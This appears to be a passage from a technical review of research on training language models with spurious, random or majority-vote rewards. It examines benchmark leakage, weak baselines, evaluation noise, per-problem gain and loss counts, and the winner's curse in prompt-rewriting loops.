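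- Correct: the answer matches the true one.
- Majority: the answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the model before training.
- Wrong: the answer matches a majority answer that is known to be wrong.
- Random: a coin comes up heads.
- Format: the response has something in the box for the final answer, whatever it is.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps it had improved under all five rules.

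| Reward | Gain (points) | Final score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +29.1 | 78.5 |
| Majority | +27.1 | 76.5 |
| Wrong | +24.1 | 73.5 |
| Random | +21.4 | 70.8 |
| Format | +13.8 | 63.2 |

The majority vote beat the coin toss by only 5.7 points, about a fifth of its total gain.

Other model families behaved differently. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0%, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8%, improved with the more informative rewards but stayed flat or got worse with the spurious ones. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models. It improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others. But Zuo and colleagues reported a 15-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the set-up probably matters as well as the model family.

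### How a coin toss can train a model

On average, a model shouldn't learn anything from a random reward. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are right, and a coin flip decides whether each one is rewarded. About eight responses are rewarded, of which about six are right, and about six of the eight unrewarded responses are right too. GRPO makes the rewarded responses more likely and the unrewarded ones less likely, so the effects on right answers cancel.

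Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a step in GRPO. The algorithm makes several small updates from one batch of responses. Once a token's probability has moved by 20% of its value at the start of the batch, clipping cancels any update that would move it further but allows updates that move it back. A token that starts at 50% can reach either limit, 40% or 60%. One that starts at 90% would have to reach 108% to hit the upper limit, so clipping can only restrict how far it falls. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

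One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python. It did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. The answers with Python were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with Python to as much as 95.6%.

More frequent use of Python can't explain all of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 21.4-point gain from random rewards. If every answer had contained code and 60.9% had been right, the gain would have been 11.5 points. But a direct test showed that using Python does matter. When Shao and colleagues made each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the model's accuracy rose 15 points without any training, from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. It also lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose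 Qwen2.5-7B, which already wrote code in 92% of its answers and did better without it. Nearly all of that model's gain from training came from problems on which it stopped using code.

The evidence for the clipping explanation is weaker. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though some runs improved or declined by chance. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards raised accuracy under one random seed and lowered it under another, while accuracy stayed flat with two algorithms that follow the true gradient more closely. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues kept clipping as their explanation and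 warned that such gains do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

### Had the model seen the questions before?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed the simpler explanation that the benchmark questions and their solutions were in Qwen's training data, and that almost any training helps the model retrieve them. To test this, they gave models the first part of a question and had them continue it. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the MATH-500 question word for word, including its condition about 2²⁴, and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

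The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the question exactly after seeing 60% of it.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Its training data therefore probably included the MATH-500 questions.

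The gains in *Spurious Rewards* show the same split. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, every reward except the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. They trained on 700 problems and tested on 300. Exact matches on long decimals are rare, so the correct reward gave partial credit for being close:

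reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b the true one. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 samples from the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these largely disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding the opposite of the correct answer quickly ruined the model.

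Wu and colleagues conclude that this rules out mathematical ability as the cause of the MATH-500 gains. Their conclusion is too strong, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in type as well as age. A habit that helps with competition problems might do little for a ten-step calculation with decimals.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the model for signs that it was recalling answers. They copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the starting one and found that layers 18 to 20 were critical for recovering the new right answers. Llama showed no such pattern. They could also raise or lower the Qwen model's score on leaked benchmarks by scaling some of its neurons up or down. But they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so a question that improved for some other reason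 would also be counted. Scores also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, their clean control, and the same questions improved there whichever reward they used. Yan and colleagues attribute this to formatting and existing abilities.

### Gains without leaked questions

Leakage explains why the gains are largest for Qwen models on old benchmarks, and a single sentence can reproduce most of those gains because of the Python habit. These explanations overlap, since Qwen's continuations of truncated questions sometimes contained Python too, so the habit may partly be how the model recalls solutions. But Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which word-for-word recall wouldn't allow.

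Separating leakage from ability requires tasks that a model is good at but hasn't seen. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found two such tasks, the Operation and Counterfactual puzzles in KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B showed signs of leakage on them, but both often found the right answer within several attempts. The table gives starting scores in percent and gains in points.

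| Model and task | Start | Correct | Majority | Random | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | +30.2 | +28.6 | +16.7 | +14.5 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | +55.2 | +29.2 | +26.4 | +10.0 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | 17.2 | +62.4 | −0.9 | +13.6 | +4.4 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | +6.1 | +5.2 | −5.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | +15.6 | +6.8 | +8.8 | +8.4 |
| Llama, Counterfactual | 86.4 | +2.4 | −3.2 | +0.8 | −0.8 |

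Random rewards helped both models on Operation, so such gains can occur without leakage or a Qwen model. On most of the harder puzzles, random rewards had no effect or hurt performance. The paper concludes that spurious rewards work when a model can already do the task. But for Llama on Operation, the format reward gave nearly the same gain as the random one, so better-formatted answers may explain most of Llama's gain.

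Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, went further by using freshly generated arithmetic problems and two saved versions of OLMo-2. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after the model had begun a stage with more task-focused data. Both learned from the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each set of responses.

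| Responses written by | Model trained | Start (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more each time. The training data was the same, so the difference must come from what each version had already learned. This counts against the theory in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that stronger models gain more because they write more correct answers for the random reward to reinforce.

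The averages don't show how much the runs varied. In the second row, the 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, but the best run gained 66.5, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and state the answer in a set format. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The training prompts contained no questions to remember or solve, so training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Part of the gain may have come from putting the answer in the required format.

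Random rewards can therefore produce a gain without leakage. None of these experiments shows how much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 21.4-point gain on MATH-500 came from recall.

### Starting scores that were too low

Some of those points may not reflect any improvement. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. In most of the papers the starting scores were much too low, and several trained models did worse than a properly tested starting model. The low scores probably had ordinary causes, such as the prompt format, the sampling temperature, the token limit and the program that reads the answers.

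They report a starting score of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. From that baseline, the random reward raised the score by 6.5 points and the format reward lowered it by one. Zuo and colleagues reported that TTRL raised the same model's score from 46.7% to 83.4%, a gain of 36.7 points. With a baseline of 64.3%, the gain would be 19.1 points, about half as large.

Comparing Zuo and colleagues' starting scores with those in the random-reward papers reveals two more cases. One is Qwen2.5-7B in *Mirage or Method?*. The other is the distilled Llama model that *Exploration vs Exploitation* uses as evidence that random rewards work outside the Qwen family, though Zuo and colleagues gave that model a much higher token limit.

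| Model, MATH-500 | Start in the random-reward paper | After random rewards | Start measured elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 70.8% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8% | 57.5% | 60.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65.6% | 76.6% | 89.6% |

In the last two rows, the model trained on random rewards scored lower than the untrained model did elsewhere. (The Llama run also collapsed soon after reaching 76.6%.)

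These comparisons mix different test set-ups, and a better set-up might raise the trained models' scores too. Chandak and colleagues couldn't check this because, as far as they knew, the trained weights weren't public. Wu and colleagues compared the starting and trained models in one study. They found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the base models' scores, and that most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only made up for that drop. A fair test would first search for a good prompt and token limit for the starting model, then use the same settings for both models.

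### Three checks for a label-free gain

#### A random-reward placebo

The placebo repeats the training run with the same model, questions, algorithm and number of steps, but assigns rewards by coin toss. It shows how much the score can rise when the reward carries no information about correctness, whereas testing a frozen copy of the model shows only the noise in the evaluation.

In *Mirage or Method?*, majority voting beat the random-reward placebo on MATH-500 by 11.9 points for Qwen and 10.9 for Llama. It also beat the format reward for both models, which is decent evidence that the votes helped. On Operation, voting raised Qwen's score by 29.2 points, but this was only 2.8 points more than the placebo did. A study that reported only the 29.2-point gain would have credited all of it to the votes. For Llama, voting was 2.0 points worse than the placebo on Operation, and on Counterfactual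 it was worse for both models.

One placebo run isn't enough because the results vary so much by seed. In the second row of Mao and colleagues' table, a researcher who saw only one of the 16 runs would probably have concluded from 15 of them that random rewards do little.

A lack of improvement under random rewards also doesn't prove that majority voting taught the model any mathematics. A response without a readable answer can't match the majority, so voting consistently rewards good formatting, while a random reward does so only by chance. The format reward is the better control for this effect.

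#### A second model family

A gain that appears in both Qwen and Llama is less likely to come from leaked data or behaviour specific to one model family. Switching from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 doesn't provide the same check, because Yan and colleagues found the same signs of leakage in Qwen3-8B. Llama shows some signs of leakage too. When given 80% of each MATH-500 question, Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.8% of the questions exactly.

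If the method fails on a model from a second family, the result is harder to interpret. The method may depend on a quirk of the first model, or the second model may be too weak at the task for its votes to be useful.

#### Questions written after the training cutoff

Testing on new questions rules out recall of their answers, but not gains from formatting, from finishing within the token limit or from a habit such as writing Python, all of which carry over to new questions. Mao and colleagues saw gains from random rewards on new problems.

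New competitions also have few problems, and later models may have trained on them. AIME 2025 was published after Qwen2.5 was trained, but its problems may be in the training data of a model trained in 2026. Generated problems avoid both difficulties but test a narrower skill.

#### Who has run them

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including spurious rewards as controls. *Mirage or Method?*, also a 2026 conference paper, comes closest to running all three checks on majority voting. Its clean puzzles show no signs of leakage, but it chose them by the partial-question test rather than by date.

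Wilson and colleagues computed the updates that majority votes, true answers and random rewards would each produce from the same responses, using five models from the Qwen and Llama families. In the starting Qwen3-4B model, the majority vote's errors on different questions were about as unrelated to each other as random-reward updates were. This supports their argument that the errors cancel, but the comparison covers the directions of updates, not the accuracy of trained models.

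Chen and colleagues tested JURY-RL on Qwen and Llama models. They compared it with baselines that included majority voting, two confidence-based rewards and true answers, but no random reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which describes another label-free training method, doesn't include a random-reward comparison either.

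## Counting which problems were gained and which were lost

A model that used to get 60 of 100 problems right and now gets 65 right may have gained 5 problems and lost none, or gained 25 and lost 20. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so researchers test the model on the same problems before and after training and record which ones it gained (wrong before, right after) and which it lost (right before, wrong after). The change in accuracy is the share gained minus the share lost.

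Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted gains and losses separately for almost 30 combinations of models and training methods. They argue that a benchmark of facts shouldn't treat remembering one US president as making up for forgetting another. They also note that guessing produces false gains and losses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 40%. If it retakes the test without further training and guesses again, 15% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these chance flips, but their formula gives only 12% here, because it multiplies the lucky answers (20% of the questions) by the model's overall error rate (60%) instead of its error rate on guessed questions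 (75%).

### Majority-vote training, problem by problem

Lin and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, kept a ledger for TTRL, which trains a model on its own majority votes. For each problem they compared the share of right responses at the start of training (averaged over the first three checkpoints) with the share at the end (the last five). Across three models and two benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the main categories were:

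- Stable, 44.5%: the model was right at least 70% of the time at the start and at least 60% at the end.
- Degraded, 21.6%: it started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 points.
- Learned, 0.7%: it went from under 15% to at least 50%.

Lin and colleagues conclude that TTRL mostly sharpens answers the model could already give, and that degraded problems outnumber learned ones by 31 to 1. That ratio depends heavily on how they define the two categories. They count a problem that falls from 75% to 54% as degraded, but they don't count one that rises from 20% to 100% as learned, because it started too high.

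The results also differ greatly between models. These are the figures for MATH-500:

| Model | Stable | Learned | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.8% | 0.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0% | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Llama's 269 degraded problems on this benchmark make up nearly four-fifths of all the degraded cases in the pooled figure.

They are also hard to reconcile with Llama's reported accuracy, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Llama's degraded problems fell by an average of 63 points, so they can't have ended above 37% on average. Even if every other category ended as high as its definition and average change allow, overall accuracy would be only about 31%. Perhaps the 52.1% comes from an earlier, better checkpoint. If so, the average at the end of the run would have shown the damage, although Lin and colleagues say that the average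 hid it.

#### The flip rate as a warning

In these runs, the flip rate (how often majority answers change between steps) rose early, while different answers competed. It then fell as each problem settled on one answer, and accuracy dropped visibly only after that. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or getting right much less often, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training.

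A falling flip rate is ambiguous, though, because it also falls when a model settles on right answers. And if the model's samples all agree on a wrong answer from the start, the majority answer never flips.

Lin and colleagues built a method called TTRL-Guard around this signal. It shrinks the reward while a problem's majority answer keeps changing, and gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips most further updates on a contested problem once that problem has settled. On MATH-500, the share of problems on which Llama got worse, including milder losses, fell from 60.2% under TTRL to 28.0% under TTRL-Guard, and accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 52.1% under TTRL. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 15.8% to 5.4%, and accuracy was one point higher. The method mainly prevents losses, since the learned share stayed at 1% or below for both models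 on this benchmark.

The headline 54% relative improvement over TTRL on AIME 2025 is a rise from 15.6% to 24.1%, or two to three more problems solved. Lin and colleagues warn that the settings may need tuning for each dataset, and tuning them for accuracy requires labels.

### An unchanged model that seems to change

Lin and colleagues didn't run a frozen control, an unchanged copy of the starting model put through the same evaluation. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Phantom Gains*, and the copy appeared to lose abilities without any training. Qwen3-8B, with no further training, answered 200 MATH-500 problems twice, choosing the most likely token at each step, which in principle gives the same text every time. Nine problems went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. If the model had been trained between the two passes, a researcher could have reported that training made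 it lose three problems for every two it gained.

The main cause was batching. A server processes many requests together, and the contents of the batch affect the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last decimal place of a token's score. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model picks, and therefore all the text that follows. On one geometry problem, the two responses were identical for 1,523 characters, then diverged, with one ending in the correct answer, 180, and the other in 120.

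Xu and colleagues tested this explanation. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between passes, compared with 4 when requests ran one at a time. Batching therefore caused most of the changes, but a user can't remove the rest by changing how they send requests.

Their remedy was to sample 128 responses per problem and work with the solve rate, the share that are right. A problem becomes "solved" at 59% or above and "unsolved" below 41%, and keeps its previous status in between. The limits are two standard errors either side of one half:

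½ ± 2 × √(1 / (4 × 128)) = 0.50 ± 0.09

By this rule, the untrained model lost one problem and gained none. Judging by single answers had been very unreliable. One of the nine problems counted as lost that way had a solve rate of 89.8% both times, and the solve rate for one of the six counted as gained had fallen from 13.3% to 2.3%.

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) had already measured the chance rate this way. It counted how often an image classifier forgot its training examples, then repeated the count on a copy that received the same updates in shuffled form.

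### Problems the model had never solved

To find out whether training adds new abilities or only sharpens old ones, some researchers use an expansion statistic, which counts the problems that the starting model got wrong in every sample but the trained model solves at least once. Xu and colleagues tested this statistic by evaluating an untrained model twice on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. The model missed 25 problems in all 128 samples of the first evaluation, then solved 7 of those in the second, so the statistic counted 7 problems as expansion without any training.

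A problem can easily go from unsolved to solved by chance. If its true solve rate is 0.5%, it has a 53% chance of no successes in 128 samples. When that happens, it still has a 47% chance of at least one success in the next 128.

All seven expansions were single successes, so requiring two successes would remove them, but that rule was not enough across more comparisons. Xu and colleagues had evaluated the untrained model at the start of every training run, which gave them 11 evaluations and 110 ordered pairs. Over those pairs, the two-success rule still counted 5.8% of the unsolved problems as expanded. A majority-vote run scored 4.8% by the same rule, slightly below the rate for the untrained model. The false rate came close to zero only when the rule required five successes.

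They replaced the threshold with a separate test for each problem. First they pooled the 11 evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 samples per problem. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of doing at least this well after training if the successes were scattered at random over all 1,536 samples. For a problem with no successes in the baseline:

- One success after training: 128 / 1,536 = 0.083
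- Two successes: (128 × 127) / (1,536 × 1,535) = 0.007

A detection required at least two successes, and would have required seven with a single baseline of 128 samples. The procedure also corrects for testing 60 problems at once. As a check, Xu and colleagues held out each of the 11 untrained evaluations in turn and treated it as the trained model. The test found no improvement in any of them.

### Seven failures and their controls

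Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in several ways, each for three rounds on 256 problems. The main self-training version kept solutions that agreed with the majority answer among eight. A second version, called STaR, kept the model's own solutions that matched the true answer. A third used correct solutions from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Controls exposed seven false conclusions from their evaluations.

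| What went wrong | False conclusion | Control |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | An untrained model loses more than it gains | Frozen control, many samples |
| One success counted as expansion | Majority voting reaches 14% of unsolved problems | Frozen control for this statistic |
| Fixed token limit | Learning from the teacher is the most destructive method | Share of cut-off answers at each checkpoint |
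| Too few problems | Two methods do not differ | Calculation of the sample needed |
| One training seed | Majority voting loses less than STaR | At least three seeds |
| Too few safety prompts | Self-training cuts refusals by 10 points | More prompts |
| Chance rate measured once | The two-success rule is free of false positives | Many evaluations of the untrained model |

The token limit mattered because the student copied its teacher's long-winded style. After one round, the limit cut off 65.3% of its answers, up from 16.5%. By the end, the student had lost 177 problems and gained 161. Among answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, the largest rise of any method. That figure probably overstates the student's accuracy, since answers to easy problems are more likely to finish.

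Counting gained and lost problems also requires many more problems than comparing averages does, because only problems the model solves about half the time are likely to change status. A pilot with 112 problems produced 24 changes per method, but about 249 were needed to detect the difference it suggested. Xu and colleagues therefore built a set of 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved between 25% and 75% of the time in a first round of eight samples.

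The safety result came from ten harmful requests. With 50 requests, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points in three runs on the same stored majority-vote models. The 11.5-point drop was statistically significant, but neither of the other runs reproduced it. Xu and colleagues claim only that any change is smaller than about 11 points.

The last failure in the table, running too few evaluations of the frozen control, is the least obvious because having a control at all may seem sufficient. The false rate of the two-success rule ranges from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four of the 11 untrained evaluations are used. It took nine evaluations to get reliably within two percentage points of the rate from all 11.

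#### One method, three seeds

A training seed sets a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Xu and colleagues compared three seeds for each of two methods on the same 175 problems.

| Method | Seed | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 0 | 27 | 19 |
| STaR | 1 | 23 | 17 |
| STaR | 2 | 22 | 10 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 20 | 11 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 19 | 29 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 18 | 24 |

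Majority voting gained more problems than it lost with the first seed (+4.0 points of accuracy) and lost more than it gained with the other two (−2.8 and −1.0 points). With only the first seed, the method would have looked successful, and an error bar computed by resampling the problems would not have revealed the risk that another seed could lower accuracy. The spread between seeds here was about three times as wide as such an error bar.

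Duan (2026) found much the same on a larger scale in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, which compared 18 trained versions of two small base models. The runs came from different research groups and used different methods, most of which trained with true answers. On problems that the base model rarely solved, sampling noise explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in a single run's gains. Another 28% to 36% was common to runs on the same base model, and the remaining 60% or so was specific to the run. Averages over several runs were much more reproducible. A list of the problems gained and lost in one run is therefore weak evidence about which problems the method would fix next time.

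### Self-training against an outside teacher

For a fair comparison, Xu and colleagues trained on the same stream of problems with a similar number of examples, and tested every model on the 60 AIME problems. They also added a reinforcement learning version, which is closer to TTRL because it penalises answers that lose the vote instead of just dropping them. The last three columns show the number of problems with a detected improvement, grouped by how often the untrained model solved them in 1,408 samples.

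| Training signal | Accuracy change (points) | Never solved (10) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, seed 0 | +3.3 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Majority vote, seed 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Majority vote, seed 2 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Majority vote, reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| True answers (STaR) | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Teacher, seed 0 | +13.0 | 3 | 7 | 26 |
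| Teacher, seed 1 | +14.7 | 4 | 7 | 26 |
| Teacher, seed 2 | +15.8 | 2 | 6 | 25 |
| No training | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times, the model improved on 8 to 11 with the teacher and on 0 to 2 with self-training. The teacher added solutions that the model itself rarely or never wrote. Access to true answers can't explain the difference in gains, because STaR had that access too.

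The teacher also raised accuracy far more overall, which alone could produce more detections among the hard problems. Xu and colleagues checked this with a regression that accounts for each method's overall gain, and the teacher's extra effect on the odds of solving the 22 hard problems was still about 6.8 times STaR's. They say that self-training had no such extra effect, but their table shows one for STaR, the reference for the other methods.

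The result is inconclusive for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. Over all the runs, the teacher improved five of them and self-training improved two, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.35). So the evidence is about problems the model rarely solved, and doesn't settle whether either method creates an ability the model lacked.

It also comes from one model family and three rounds of light training, about 270 updates in all. STaR found a correct solution to over 80% of the training problems, which were much easier than AIME. A loop that picks harder problems, or runs for much longer, might do better.

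### Losses while accuracy rises

Self-training destroyed some abilities in these experiments. On the 1,163 borderline problems, majority voting raised accuracy from 55.0% to 59.0%, but the model lost 88 problems it used to solve. STaR raised accuracy to 60.6%, but the model lost 106. An untrained model tested over the same number of checkpoints lost a median of 8.

Most of the losses were large. In 20 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, no problem's solve rate moved by more than 23.4 points. Under majority voting, 60 of the 88 losses were bigger than that, as were 58 of the 106 under STaR. In one problem, the model had to write 199 in binary and subtract the number of zeros from the number of ones. It got this right in 104 of 128 samples before majority-vote training and in 8 of 128 afterwards. In the example Xu and colleagues print, the trained model still converts 199 to 11000111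 correctly but counts six ones instead of five.

The borderline problems were chosen because their results change easily, so 88 in 1,163 is not a typical rate of forgetting. On the 200 ordinary MATH-500 problems, majority voting lost two, STaR lost one, and the untrained model also lost one.

This supports Lin and colleagues' claim that majority-vote training can do real damage even as the average score rises, but it gives little support to their ratio of 31 to 1. On the full set, Xu and colleagues' first seed gained 145 problems and lost 88, and even the worst seed lost only about 1.5 for each one gained. However, the definitions and models differ, and most of these runs dropped losing answers instead of penalising them.

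Noise probably doesn't explain most of the losses Lin and colleagues report either. They averaged many responses over several checkpoints, so the problem with single answers doesn't apply, and an average drop of 63 points is far beyond chance. Cut-off answers are a more plausible concern, since Lin and colleagues limited responses to 3,072 tokens and don't report how many reached that limit.

Xu and colleagues suggest that losses require both unreliable votes and problems the model could already solve. This fits Llama, which lost a lot on MATH-500 but had nothing to lose on AIME 2025, where it started at 0%. They had expected the most damage from training on AIME itself, where only 26% to 30% of the votes were right, but they found none. Their suggestion explains this too, because the untrained model reliably solved only eight of the 60 problems and so had little to lose.

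#### A vote that looked healthier as the model failed

The reinforcement-learning version trained normally on borderline problems but collapsed into endless repetition on the harder stream used for the AIME tests. All three seeds saw the same problems in the same order, but one collapsed after the first round of training, one after the second and one after the third.

In the run that collapsed after the second round, the average share of responses agreeing with the majority had risen from 78% to 86% between the first and second rounds, and the share of majority answers that were correct had risen from 77.9% to 85.1%. After the model trained on those votes, its accuracy on AIME fell from 29.5% to 9.0%, and the share of answers that were cut off rose from 47% to 96%. Even checking the pseudo-labels against the true answers to the training problems would not have revealed the coming collapse.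 The length of the test answers was a better warning, since nearly half of them were already reaching the limit.

In the longest run, however, the share of correct votes fell from 77.0% to 49.8%. The vote can therefore move in either direction before a collapse, so it is unsafe to use as the only signal for when to stop.

### When the starting model overtakes the trained one

Counting gained and lost problems from one attempt each misses solutions that a model can still find with more attempts. Suppose the starting model solves problem A in 30% of samples and problem B in 3%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.2%. Average pass@1 rises from 16.5% to 45.1%. With 64 attempts, though, the starting model solves 93% of such problems on average and the trained model only 56%, because the trained model rarely solves B. The two pass@k curves cross somewhere between 1 and 64 attempts.

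Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, measured such a crossover with Qwen3-4B. The model saw two examples of a text transformation and had to write a short program that also worked on further examples. An exact checker ran each program, and the model trained on its own programs that passed. After two rounds, the results on two sets of 200 tasks were:

| Tasks | Attempts | Starting model | Trained model |
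|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

Training increased the number of tasks solved with eight attempts per task but reduced the number solved with 64. At 64 attempts, the starting model solved 6 to 15 more tasks than the model from each of the four training runs, on both sets. These comparisons all use the same single measurement of the starting model, so they are less independent than they look. The feedback was perfectly reliable, so wrong labels can't have caused the loss at 64 attempts.

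Strozzi also found false zeros. The starting model seemed unable to do some types of task because it failed all three to five examples of each, but in a larger sample it solved 5% to 38% of tasks of those types. Training could easily have appeared to teach the model tasks it could already sometimes solve.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes a team that cancelled a planned longer training run after a comparison of this kind. The starting model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. After ordinary reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model solved 19, and none of the ten that the starting model had missed. A difference of one problem in 30 is no evidence of a loss, but cancelling the run was reasonable because the trained model solved no new problems. Other researchers report that models trained for much longer, on varied tasks and with periodic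 resets of the reference model, do solve problems that the starting model never solved. Neither Strozzi nor this team tested that method.

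## Loops that keep whichever change scores better

Many systems improve a model without changing its weights. They rewrite its instructions or the program around it, score each new version on a small set of tasks, and keep the version with the best score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a simple loop of this kind. It starts from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." Each round has three steps:

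1. The model reads its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction.
2. The model answers the same small set of questions, called the selection set, with each version.
3. If the best of the four scores higher than the current instruction, it becomes the current instruction.

The questions in the selection set come with correct answers, so these experiments are not self-improvement without labels. They are useful here because the grades contain no errors, which isolates the effect of luck when scoring on few questions. A loop that graded its own answers would have grading errors as well as this luck.

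### The winner's curse

A score on 16 questions is partly luck. The highest of four scores tends to be a lucky one, so it is too high on average even though each score is unbiased on its own. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the prize is worth.

Hu and Tang calculate its size from two standard deviations. The first, s, is the spread of the candidates' true accuracies. The second, e, is the spread of the chance error specific to each candidate's score on the selection set. As the number of questions n grows, e shrinks, because e² = v/n, where v is the variance of that error per question. For two rewrites that differ in correctness on 10% of questions, v is about 0.05.

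The measured scores then have a spread of σ = √(s² + e²). The best of K scores lies κσ above the average of all K, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16). On average, only a share h = s²/σ² of a measured difference between candidates is real. The winner's real lead is therefore hσκ, and the rest is luck:

overstatement = (1 − h) × σ × κ

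This example has four candidates with a true spread of 3 points and a v of 0.05. All figures except h are in percentage points, and small mismatches come from rounding.

| Questions | e | σ | h | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 0.22 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.82 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

The current instruction's score also includes chance error, which affects the comparison with all four candidates equally. This error averages to zero on a fresh set of questions, so the formula leaves it out.

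The formula also leaves out the last step of the loop, which rejects the winner unless it beats the current instruction. This filter adds bias even with a single candidate. Suppose a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by 5 points and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 5 points. The rewrite will look better than the current instruction 16% of the time. In those cases the loop records an average gain of 2.6 points, which is 7.6 points above the true effect.

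### What the loops reported and what they gained

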